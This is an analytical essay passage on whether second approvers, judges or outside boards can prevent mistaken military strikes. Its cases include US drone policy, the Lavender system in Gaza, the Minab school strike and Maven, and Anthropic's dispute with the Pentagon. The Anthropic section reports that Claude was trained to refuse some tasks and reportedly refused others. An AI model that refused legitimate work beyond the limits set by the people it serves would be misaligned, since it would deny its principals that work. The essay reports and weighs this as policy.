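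Targeting officers know their work and understand that a mistake can kill people, but they may be exhausted or frightened, and a superior may be waiting for them to say yes. An hour-long experiment also can't reproduce what happens after someone has approved hundreds of correct proposals in a row. An enemy may study the software to deceive it, so the software's mistakes may be harder to spot than the random ones in most experiments.

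Reviewers in war also get much less feedback. Experimenters know which answers were right, but the Pentagon had published no findings months after the strike on the school in Minab. An approver who never learns of a mistake cannot improve, and has less reason to expect anyone to notice poor work. The loss of effort in the 2018 experiments is therefore a more serious concern for armed forces than for factories, where customers eventually return faulty products.

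A defence ministry can therefore learn little about its own staff from the exact percentages. Most of these experiments used scripted advice, so progress in AI does not make the results obsolete, though it does make real mistakes rarer. The causes of error are more likely to carry over than the percentages, because related problems appeared in different settings. A shared wrong cue misled volunteers in a drone simulation, students on a simulated flight did no better with a partner watching the same screen, and heavy workloads made nurses less likely to check properly.

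All the experiments with a measurable error rate concern matters of fact, such as whether an aircraft is hostile. A strike approver must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and there is no known correct answer to check that judgment against. Two approvers who disagree about proportionality may both have understood the facts, and requiring a second approver could be valuable because it makes them argue the question. The experiments don't test that benefit.

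### What would make a second approval useful

Separate information matters most because it is the only remedy for a flaw in the shared file. In the earlier calculation, adding a third reader of the file lowered the number of wrong targets approved from 2.2 to 2.0. If the second reviewer instead had a source that exposed half of the shared flaws, such as a new photograph of the house, the number would fall to about 1.2. A different AI model may not provide separate information if it uses the same old photograph as the first. Likewise, three senior officials deciding whether to approve a system may share the mistakes of a test report they all rely on.

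The second approver should also make an initial judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation or the first approver's decision. This is difficult because the approver can infer from receiving a file that someone already supports the target. Mixing in some rejected targets would make the approver less sure of the expected answer. Holbrook's study also shows that an initial judgement offers little protection if people can abandon it when the AI's recommendation differs. A better rule would keep the initial judgement on record and require new evidence before anyone changed it to match the AI.

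The second approver needs enough time to consult the separate source. ARI's five-second minimum would not be enough, and 86 seconds might be enough only for targets whose imagery is already on the screen. A force with too few approvers would do better to give a careful second check to the strikes most likely to kill civilians than to spend a few seconds on every strike.

Finally, the second approver needs the power to refuse a strike without first persuading the person who wants it. Otherwise, an approver who finds a mistake can't stop the strike unless someone else agrees. Skitka's co-pilots had responsibility but no button to press. A more senior commander could review a refusal, but the strike should wait during the review.

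## Layered approval in drone strikes, Gaza and Iran

Between 2013 and 2017, officials from several US departments could hold up one another's plans to kill suspected terrorists outside war zones. Some had their own intelligence, and most did not work for the agency that wanted the strike. Israel's approvals in Gaza from October 2023 and American approvals in Iran in 2026 were faster and covered far more targets. All three campaigns killed civilians whom the approval procedure should have protected. In some of the best-documented cases, someone on the attacking side had information that could have stopped the strike, but the people who approved the strike either did not receive that information or did not act on it.

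### Approving a name

President Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Guidance of May 2013 set out the American procedure. The American Civil Liberties Union, which had sued for the text, obtained a redacted copy in 2016. The guidance applied outside "areas of active hostilities", so it covered drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia but not the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) or the military first nominated a person. The nominating agency's lawyers checked the case, and the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from across the government, wrote a profile. Counterterrorism officials from several departments then reviewed the case and sent it to the departments' deputy heads. If the senior officials all agreed, the head of the nominating agency could approve the name after informing the president. If they disagreed, or if the target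 was American, the president decided.

A target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and capture had to be unfeasible. Officials also had to review the approved names every year. Most of these layers applied to the name, so they could not establish who was in a particular car months later. Under the guidance, the people carrying out the strike had to make that judgment, with "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. All the approvers belonged to the executive branch, which is one reason some lawyers proposed a drone court.

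| Rules | Who approved the target | Standard for protecting civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | The nominating agency's head if senior officials agreed, otherwise the president | Near certainty that none would be hurt |
| Trump, 2017 | Commanders and agencies, under a general plan for each country | Near certainty by default, with exceptions |
| Biden, 2022 | The president, for each name | Near certainty |
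| Trump, 2025 | Commanders, according to CBS News | Not public |

The 2017 rules no longer required an imminent threat to Americans or routine review of each case by senior officials. The New York Times reported in 2021 that some country plans required near certainty only for women and children, and accepted "reasonable certainty" for adult men. President Joe Biden suspended these rules when he took office and replaced them in October 2022. The new rules did not cover strikes in defence of partner forces, which made up most American strikes in Somalia at the time. In February 2025 CBS News reported that Hegseth had given commanders more freedom to approve strikes and had widened the range of people they could target. Hegseth confirmed the report on social media.

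Sending a decision to the president adds caution only if the president wants it. From September 2025, US forces attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs, killing more than 100 people by the end of the year. Trump announced that he had ordered the first attack.

### What the casualty figures can show

In 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants from 2009 to 2015. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, estimated that the strikes killed between 380 and 801 civilians over the same period. Critics suspected the government of counting unidentified men as combatants, which it denied.

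The government reported 53 strikes and one non-combatant death for 2016. By its lower estimate, the rate therefore fell from about one death in seven strikes to one in 53.

The approval layers may have contributed to this fall, but the figures can't isolate their effect. The 2009–2015 total mixes years before and after the guidance. In Pakistan, where most of the early strikes took place, the decline began sooner. The Bureau counted 128 strikes and at least 89 civilian deaths there in 2010, and 50 strikes and at least 13 civilian deaths in 2012, the year before Obama issued the guidance. The guidance also introduced stricter standards and extra approvers at the same time, so any later fall in civilian deaths might be due to the near-certainty rule alone. Crews also gained experience, and the CIA was running out of al-Qaeda leaders to attack in Pakistan.

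The effects of the looser rules are just as hard to assess. US Africa Command, which runs American operations in most of Africa, reported 35 strikes in Somalia in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. The new rules may not fully explain this increase, because Trump had exempted parts of Somalia from Obama's guidance in March 2017, months before they were introduced, and the war against the Islamist group al-Shabaab was intensifying. The command also insisted for some time that its strikes had killed no civilians. In March 2019 Amnesty International alleged that five strikes had killed 14 civilians. The command rejected those findings, but weeks later it admitted that a different strike had killed a woman and a child. It said that a reporting error had kept its finding about those two deaths from its headquarters.

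A better comparison would keep the country and the kind of target the same and change only the number of approvers. The public record contains no such case, because since 2017 the rules have changed at the same time as the president, the enemy and the pace of the war.

### What the extra officials could not see

In January 2015 a US drone strike near Pakistan's border with Afghanistan killed two aid workers whom al-Qaeda was holding hostage, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Obama said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had shown no sign of them. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Obama had exempted Pakistan from the imminent-threat rule, but the strike still required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Another official reading the same surveillance reports would probably have approved it too, because the government apparently had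 no source on the hostages' whereabouts.

An added approver might have done more in Yemen. In December 2013, seven months after Obama issued the guidance, drone missiles hit a wedding convoy near Rada'a. Human Rights Watch counted 12 deaths and concluded that some, and perhaps all, of the dead were civilians. Anonymous US officials said that all were militants. An approver who knew that a wedding was taking place could have asked why the vehicles were travelling together, but knowing this would have required a local source or an analyst who could recognise a wedding procession from above.

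The US strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed 10 civilians, including seven children. Strikes in Afghanistan had their own rules, and military commanders approved this one as self-defence because they believed an aid worker's car was carrying a bomb. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, found no breach of the law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. His review found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss. He recommended giving someone in the room the job of challenging the others' assumptions. Unlike the approvers in the Pakistan case, this person would have had the necessary evidence on the screen.

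### Twenty seconds for a name in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Israeli targeting in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. They told Abraham that it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 10% were wrong. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army allowed them to rely on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name.

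One officer described spending about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Hamas's armed wing has no women, so a woman's name meant the system had made a mistake. This check could not detect when the system had confused a man with somebody else.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition. The two accounts could be partly consistent about the software, since a database can include a rating, but they conflict over what analysts did with it. The officers described what happened in practice, while much of the military's reply describes what its procedures required.

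The permission thresholds are less disputed. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers could often attack only if they expected no civilian harm, and could sometimes risk up to five deaths. The military told the newspaper that it had changed its rules after the attack but that its forces had consistently followed the law. Abraham's sources described a similar limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

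Raising the limit on expected civilian deaths can remove a layer of approval for some strikes, even though the formal requirement remains. If officers must refer any strike expected to kill more than 5 civilians to someone more senior, they must refer one expected to kill 15. If the limit rises to 20, they no longer have to refer that strike.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the reported error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people did not belong on it. The officers did not claim that Israel attacked everyone listed. A second approver spending another 20 seconds on each name would have found few of the mistaken entries, because the system reportedly confused militants with relatives, police officers and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. Finding the errors would have required the underlying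 calls and messages, and evidence of who was using the phone that week. Fifty analysts spending 20 minutes on each name would have needed about a month to review the full list.

Some of Abraham's sources also described bombing a home after the target had left it, because nobody checked again before the strike. An extra approver with current evidence of the target's location could have prevented such deaths. But applying the 20-civilian limit more carefully would not have corrected the limit itself. For that, the approver would have needed authority to judge whether the expected deaths were excessive in each case, regardless of the limit.

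On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, which had agreed its route with the army. Nobody has shown that AI played a part. The army's internal inquiry found that the people directing the drones had not received the convoy's details, had mistaken the workers for gunmen and had broken the army's rules. The army dismissed two officers. Someone with the aid agencies' plans and the power to stop the attack could have prevented it within minutes.

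Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths in the war by the end of November 2025. The ministry does not separate fighters from civilians, and its total does not show how many people died because an approval was too quick.

### A school in an old target file

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026 while teachers were calling parents to collect their children. Iranian state media at first put the death toll at 168, though some reports of its figures gave 175 or more. In April the local prosecutor lowered the toll to 156, including a six-month-old foetus. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has named 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. It puts the toll at between 157 and 168, according to AP (2026).

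The school building was once part of the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Just Security describes how, between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between them, the watchtowers came down and the school gained three public entrances. Its walls were blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school also appeared in a local business listing, and that satellite images from the months before the strike showed playground markings.

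An American analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that the analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database. The database still listed the building as military. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used the database entry to prepare the strike coordinates and did not check it against current images.

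The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list, may have been mistaken* (2026) explains that an agency is assigned to keep each entry in the database up to date. In this case that was probably Central Command's own intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence service. A person familiar with the process told the newspaper that the number of targets may have overwhelmed the staff.

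Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target after the analyst raised concerns. If so, more than one review repeated the mistake. Kaine also asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target.

According to Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders approved the strikes despite database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Common Dreams, summarising CNN's earlier report, adds that officials received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not published its own version.

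American doctrine apparently allowed commanders to proceed without target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that vetting is optional. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it.

### What Maven did

Before the war with Iran, the Pentagon used Maven to suggest targets, supply their coordinates and rank the targets by importance, according to The Washington Post. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

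None of this proves that Maven chose the school. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had prepared targets in Iran for decades and that the site was probably already on a list. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a similar view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Human analysts had missed changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or left it out of the database, while AI might have spotted both the changes and the information.

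A Bloomberg investigation in September, which drew on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, attributed more of the failure to the software. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports the officials' account that Trump's order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalise targets, and that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven helped staff prepare target lists in minutes, a task that had taken hours in earlier conflicts.

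Albergotti's sources and Bloomberg's can both be right. People made the original mistake and failed to correct the database, and others later assumed the software would catch such mistakes. This was the kind of error of omission that automation bias produces.

Palantir, which makes the Maven software, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The company may be right about what it had agreed to supply, but in that case the staff were relying on a check that nobody had promised them. After the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies, which suggests that software could have done what the staff expected if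 someone had designed it to.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion on 17 September, finding reasonable grounds to consider the strike an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said the United States had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

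The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The Bloomberg and CNN accounts instead emphasise an old record of a military building. Both could have contributed, but the public evidence does not show how they were related. If there was a report about a commander, an extra approver would have had to check that report as well as the building.

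### Who could have stopped the strike

A lawyer or general reading the target file would have seen a Revolutionary Guard facility, so another reviewer relying on the same file would probably have made the same error. US targets normally go through legal advisers to a three-star commander, so the Minab strike was not one person acting without review, although it is still unclear who approved the target.

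The added approver would have needed information from outside the file, such as the 2019 note, a recent satellite image to compare with an old one, or the school's website. The Pentagon's list of protected sites might not have helped. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office that dealt with civilian harm, told AP that the no-strike list was known to be out of date. Hegseth's cuts to the office stopped its work updating the list.

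That office's specialists were in some ways the extra check that the Minab strike lacked. Civilian-harm teams map the people and buildings around a target and look for safer ways to attack it. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg. They had the right skills, but their role was advisory, so a commander in a hurry could still have rejected their advice.

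A basic search need not have delayed the war. If an analyst spent ten minutes comparing each target with public maps, websites and a current image, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or just over two working days for ten analysts. At the later average of 340 targets a day, eight analysts could have kept up. Ten minutes would not be enough to find every hidden clinic, but this school was easy to find. Iran shut down its internet on the first day of the war, so analysts would have needed to save some of the material beforehand.

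The ignored warnings were a different kind of failure, because senior commanders reportedly knew that their intelligence was old and accepted the risk. Another warning might have changed nothing. An extra approver could have stopped the strike only by refusing to approve it until someone had looked at the site again, and would have needed enough independence to do so on the first day of a war the president had ordered.

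Albergotti says reviewers normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for software to compare images pixel by pixel. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab. Reviewers who saw only the old file would have had little reason to ask for it.

### An inquiry without a public report

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. By early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency studies all the available images and intelligence. CNN's sources suspected that leaders wanted to avoid an embarrassing finding. A US official replied that a separate, independent investigation had replaced the third stage.

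A general from outside Central Command, which carried out the strike, led that investigation and submitted an initial version of the findings in April. Despite the general's independence, the findings went back to Central Command, which kept them. The US official said the command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers. CNN's sources complained that only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned, even though other commanders were still launching strikes and could have used it to avoid mistakes.

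After the Kabul strike in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained its operation in less than a month. In June 2026, Trump said of the Minab strike, "I don't think it was us." He later conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that anyone could produce a conclusive report.

In mid-October the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials told Bloomberg the investigation had been all but complete for months, and that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. Both versions of the annual defence bill contain language meant to force the report's release. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days to send the final report to the armed services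 committee, but that period would begin only when the investigation was complete.

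## Whether an outsider could hold a veto over lethal force

Everyone who could have stopped the Minab strike answered to the president who had ordered the war, and so did the officials who held back the report on the strike. An approver outside the executive branch would be harder for a president to overrule or dismiss. In 2013 American politicians and lawyers debated giving judges a veto over the killing of suspected terrorists. Congress never created such a court, but British and American judges approve secret surveillance in advance, and their record is some evidence of what an outside veto achieves. In 2026 Anthropic tried to impose a different kind of veto by refusing to let the Pentagon use its AI model in fully autonomous weapons.

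### A judge who approves names

In 2011 a US drone in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American cleric whom the government accused of plotting attacks for al-Qaeda. No court had heard the evidence against him. In February 2013, at John Brennan's confirmation hearing for CIA director, Senator Angus King of Maine raised the idea of a court to oversee such killings, according to HuffPost. Judges would hear the evidence in secret and decide whether the government could target a particular person.

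Jeh Johnson, who had recently stepped down as the Pentagon's chief lawyer, discussed the idea in a speech that March, *Jeh Johnson Speech on "A 'Drone Court'"* (2013). He thought judges with life tenure would add independence and rigour and set an example for other countries that acquired armed drones. But he called himself a sceptic, partly because of the number of cases the court might hear. If it covered only American citizens, he hoped for fewer than one case a year, but other countries would ask why their citizens deserved less protection. If it covered everyone targeted away from a battlefield, a judge would need an office in the Pentagon and round-the-clock access to intelligence staff.

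Johnson also doubted that judges could assess most of the government's criteria for killing an American, which were that the person was a senior al-Qaeda leader planning to kill Americans, that the threat was imminent, that capture was not feasible, and that the operation would follow the law of war. He thought a court could plausibly decide only whether the person was such a leader. He had seen the feasibility of capture change several times in one night, and he feared officials would reassess it less often if they had to return to a judge each time.

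A judge could still decide that one question weeks before a strike and leave the others to the people carrying it out. The 2013 strike guidance divided the work similarly, except that officials rather than a judge approved the names.

The constitutional objection is that the president commands the armed forces, and Congress cannot hand part of that command to judges. American courts exist to settle disputes between parties. Approving secret surveillance resembles issuing a search warrant, but Johnson found no similar tradition of judges authorising the killing of an enemy. Robert Chesney, a law professor, was more optimistic. In *Drones and the War on Terror* (2013), he told a House committee that judges could have a narrow but useful and constitutional role when the target was American. Alberto Gonzales, a former attorney general, later proposed limited judicial review before the government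 killed its own citizens. Vladeck criticised this plan in detail in *Targeted Killing and Judicial Review* (2014).

The hearings would also be one-sided, since the government could not realistically invite the target. Johnson expected judges to approve almost every application because officials would bring only compelling cases, and he predicted that critics would then call the court a rubber stamp. A lawyer with security clearance could argue the target's side. The court that approves American surveillance can already appoint outside advisers, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* must name them each year. An adviser could ask how old the intelligence was and whether it might describe someone else, but could not ask the target for evidence to rebut it.

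Many judges would dislike approving lethal force. Johnson imagined them objecting that courts do not exist to issue "death warrants" on secret evidence, or to shield politicians from blame for hard decisions. American judges do pass death sentences, but only after a trial in which the defendant has a lawyer, and the defendant can then appeal.

Johnson also warned that if officials needed a judge's approval only when they knew a person's name or citizenship, they would have a reason not to find out who was at a training camp. This warning matters more now that weapons can choose targets. An autonomous weapon that attacks any vehicle matching a profile does not need a name, so a court that ruled only on named targets would never review its attacks.

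### Judges who approve surveillance

Britain requires two approvals for its most intrusive surveillance, an arrangement known as the double lock. After a minister approves a warrant, a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must also approve it before the minister can issue it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) explains that ministers can act first in urgent cases, such as an immediate threat to life, and a commissioner approves or quashes the warrant afterwards.

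Unlike a judge working alone, the commissioners can consult lawyers, inspectors and a panel of technology experts before deciding. The inspectors later check how agencies used their powers. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the office carried out 393 inspections in 2024. Its weak point is that the Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants, also sets its budget, and cut it by about 4% for 2025–26 while demand was rising.

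In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on applications to watch suspected spies and terrorists. Government lawyers normally submit a draft at least seven days before they want a decision, and may change or withdraw it after the judges raise concerns. The court's record therefore looks very different depending on whether someone counts drafts or final applications. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported both counts to Congress for 2025.

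| Requests | Considered | Refused in full | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British warrants to intercept communications, 2024 | 3,059 | 1 | Not published separately |
| British warrants to interfere with equipment, such as hacking a phone, 2024 | 3,036 | 8 | Not published separately |
| US final applications for electronic surveillance, 2025 | 250 | 0 | 8 modified |
| US draft applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches, 2025 | 257 | 3 | 82 modified, 15 refused in part |

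### What a low refusal rate can mean

British judicial commissioners refused about one in 680 interception and equipment interference warrants. This may be because judges hesitate to contradict a minister about national security. It may also be because officials prepare applications more carefully, and drop weak ones, when they know a judge will read them.

The American drafts support the second explanation. The judges approved every final application for electronic surveillance, but 100 of the 257 drafts, or 39%, were modified or at least partly refused. In Britain, commissioners asked for more information in 93 cases and refused 13 applications across all powers. Most of the 93 were approved after the applicant explained or revised the request. A modification could remove a person from surveillance or only correct a date, and neither country publishes enough detail to show how important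 the changes were.

Even a demanding judge can approve a bad application if the facts in it are wrong. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's first campaign. The surveillance court had approved all four. Finding the problems required an investigator with access to the underlying files.

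British oversight has also depended on the candour of the people under review. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to show the commissioner certain documents, which the government released only in September 2024, after the commissioner challenged the decision. More seriously, in a case about an informant known as Agent X, the domestic intelligence service MI5 gave false evidence to the High Court and to the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. This led to IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* (2026). An agency that can mislead judges who hear from both sides could more easily mislead a judge who reads only its application.

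A judge who approved strikes would face the same problem, and the outdated file on the Minab school could have misled a judge as easily as it misled the officers. Someone might have looked for a recent image if they had known a judge would ask for one, but that benefit depends on judges asking specific questions and refusing to approve a strike without answers.

### When the application is to kill

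If a commissioner quashes an urgent surveillance warrant, the agency can stop listening and destroy the recordings, but quashing a strike approval the next day cannot help anyone the strike killed. The British exception for emergencies would therefore weaken a veto over strikes much more than it weakens one over wiretaps, and armed forces would probably use it often, citing the need for speed.

A judge can also approve surveillance on uncertain evidence, because its purpose is to gather information. The agency may not yet know exactly what a suspect is doing, and the first recordings may show a mistake. The evidence for a killing has to be strong before anyone acts, and it can go out of date while a judge is reading it if the target moves or a family arrives.

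The number of cases may be the biggest practical difference. The American surveillance court received 257 draft applications in 2025, while US forces struck about four times as many targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. More judges could handle more cases, but they would need clearances, intelligence staff and enough experience to recognise a doubtful target.

### Judging the strike afterwards

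Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, preferred that judges review the decision afterwards and not take part in it. Vladeck (2013) told Congress that victims or their relatives should be able to sue for damages in ordinary courts. He accepted that existing law would defeat most such suits, but thought Congress could remove nearly all the obstacles. In such a suit, the court would hear both sides, and the facts would no longer be changing. Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official, told PBS that officials would be more careful if a court might later review their strikes and award damages. She also thought approval in advance would be unworkable.

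Congress did not pass such a law. In 2014 a federal judge dismissed a suit by relatives of three Americans, including Awlaki, whom US drones had killed in Yemen. Damages would also do little to deter a commander if the Treasury paid them, and relatives cannot sue until they know which country carried out the strike.

In December 2006, Israel's Supreme Court gave courts a role in reviewing the army's killings of suspected militants after they happen. In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, Judges Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch held that international law permits some of these killings and prohibits others. The army must examine each case beforehand, an independent investigation must examine it afterwards, and the court can scrutinise the investigation's findings. The judges left the decision to strike with the army, which avoids most of the objections to a drone court.

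Such an investigation can take years. In July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-tonne bomb on the Gaza home of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, killing him and at least 13 civilians. The government appointed a commission in 2008, and in 2011 it blamed faulty intelligence and found no grounds for criminal proceedings. Its members were a retired Supreme Court judge, a retired general and a former security-service official, so two of the three had worked for the organisations whose decision they were reviewing.

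Mistaken strikes that relied on software need to be investigated quickly, because the same fault may cause another. An investigator would need access to the software's logs and the right to warn other commanders at once. The Minab findings stayed with the command that had carried out the strike. Under the Israeli ruling, a court could have examined them.

### The supplier's veto

A company that supplies AI can restrict its use by contract or by training the model to refuse certain tasks. Either restriction works as a veto over a whole class of uses, at least until the armed force finds another supplier.

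Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first leading AI developer to deploy its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026) summarises the company's account of what followed. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September the Pentagon insisted that it be allowed "all lawful uses" of the models. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

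Anthropic considered both uses unsafe. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate operations, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Anthropic's limit on weapons was stricter than American policy, which allows autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them. A developer may know better than those officials how its model fails, but it is accountable to its shareholders rather than to voters.

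On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, barring contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the company had no proper chance to respond and that the law in question did not cover its conduct. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the Pentagon had justified the designation by saying that Anthropic kept back-door access to its models after deployment, a claim the government later abandoned.

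A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the company's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic would stop Claude from doing necessary national-security work, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority cited tasks the model had reportedly refused, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

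Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December, so the designation remains in force.

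The dispute shows that a supplier's veto offers little protection against a mistaken strike. Anthropic has no access to its models after deployment, so it cannot see which targets the Pentagon chooses or stop an attack. A model that refused a task in the middle of an operation might also endanger troops, so a force has a fair reason to want to know every restriction in advance. The veto can also be expensive for the company. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) points out that the appeals court's reading of the law could expose other American suppliers to the same treatment. They therefore have a strong reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers.

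Such limits would have more authority if Congress set them. The Senate's draft defence bill already contains similar prohibitions on autonomous lethal force and some domestic monitoring, and a defence secretary could not avoid them by changing supplier.

### Where prior approval could work

An outsider's approval is useful only if the facts stay the same long enough to examine, there are few enough cases to review properly, and a wrong refusal is easy to correct. Most decisions to field a weapon or targeting tool meet all three conditions, but most individual strikes in a war fail at least one.

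| Decision | How long the facts usually last | Could an outsider approve it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Fielding an autonomous weapon or targeting tool for stated uses | Months, until the software or its use changes | Yes |
| Adding a named person to a target list outside a war | Weeks or months | Yes, on the person's identity and role |
| Striking a fixed site in a planned operation | Days or weeks | Only for a small number of sites |
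| Striking a moving target | Minutes or hours | Rarely |
| Intercepting a missile | Seconds | No |

The constitutional objection is also weaker if an outside body approves weapons or tools rather than individual attacks, because Congress already decides which weapons to fund and what tests they must pass, and the president would still command every attack. If the body refused to let a weapon be fielded, engineers could fix the fault and apply again.

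When targets are named people, the number of cases an outsider must review depends on whether software produces the list. A court could hear a few cases a year against suspected terrorists far from any battlefield, but it could not hear one for each of the 37,000 people whom Israel's Lavender system reportedly marked. That is 144 times the number of applications the American surveillance court received in 2025. An outsider could still examine the software's method once. If a judge learned that about one name in ten was wrong, the judge could forbid officers to rely on the list until they had checked the intelligence behind each name.

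Fixed sites are the hardest case. An outsider with recent images could have refused the strike on the school in Minab without endangering any troops. But somebody outside the executive would have had to see much of the plan for a surprise attack to find that school among more than 1,000 targets. A government might accept that for a few sites next to homes or schools, if it trusted the reviewer to keep the secret. For other fixed sites, and for almost all strikes on moving targets, the outsider's role would have to begin after the attack, with an investigation that the attacking command does not control.

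## How such a board or approval step could be designed

A legislature that wanted outsiders to review targeting software would have to decide who sits on the board, what they may see and what happens when a minister disagrees with them. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) discuss similar choices for AI companies in *How to design an AI ethics board*. Much of their advice would suit a defence ministry. But a company board gets most of its influence from its contract and its members' freedom to speak in public or resign in protest, and military secrecy weakens all of these.

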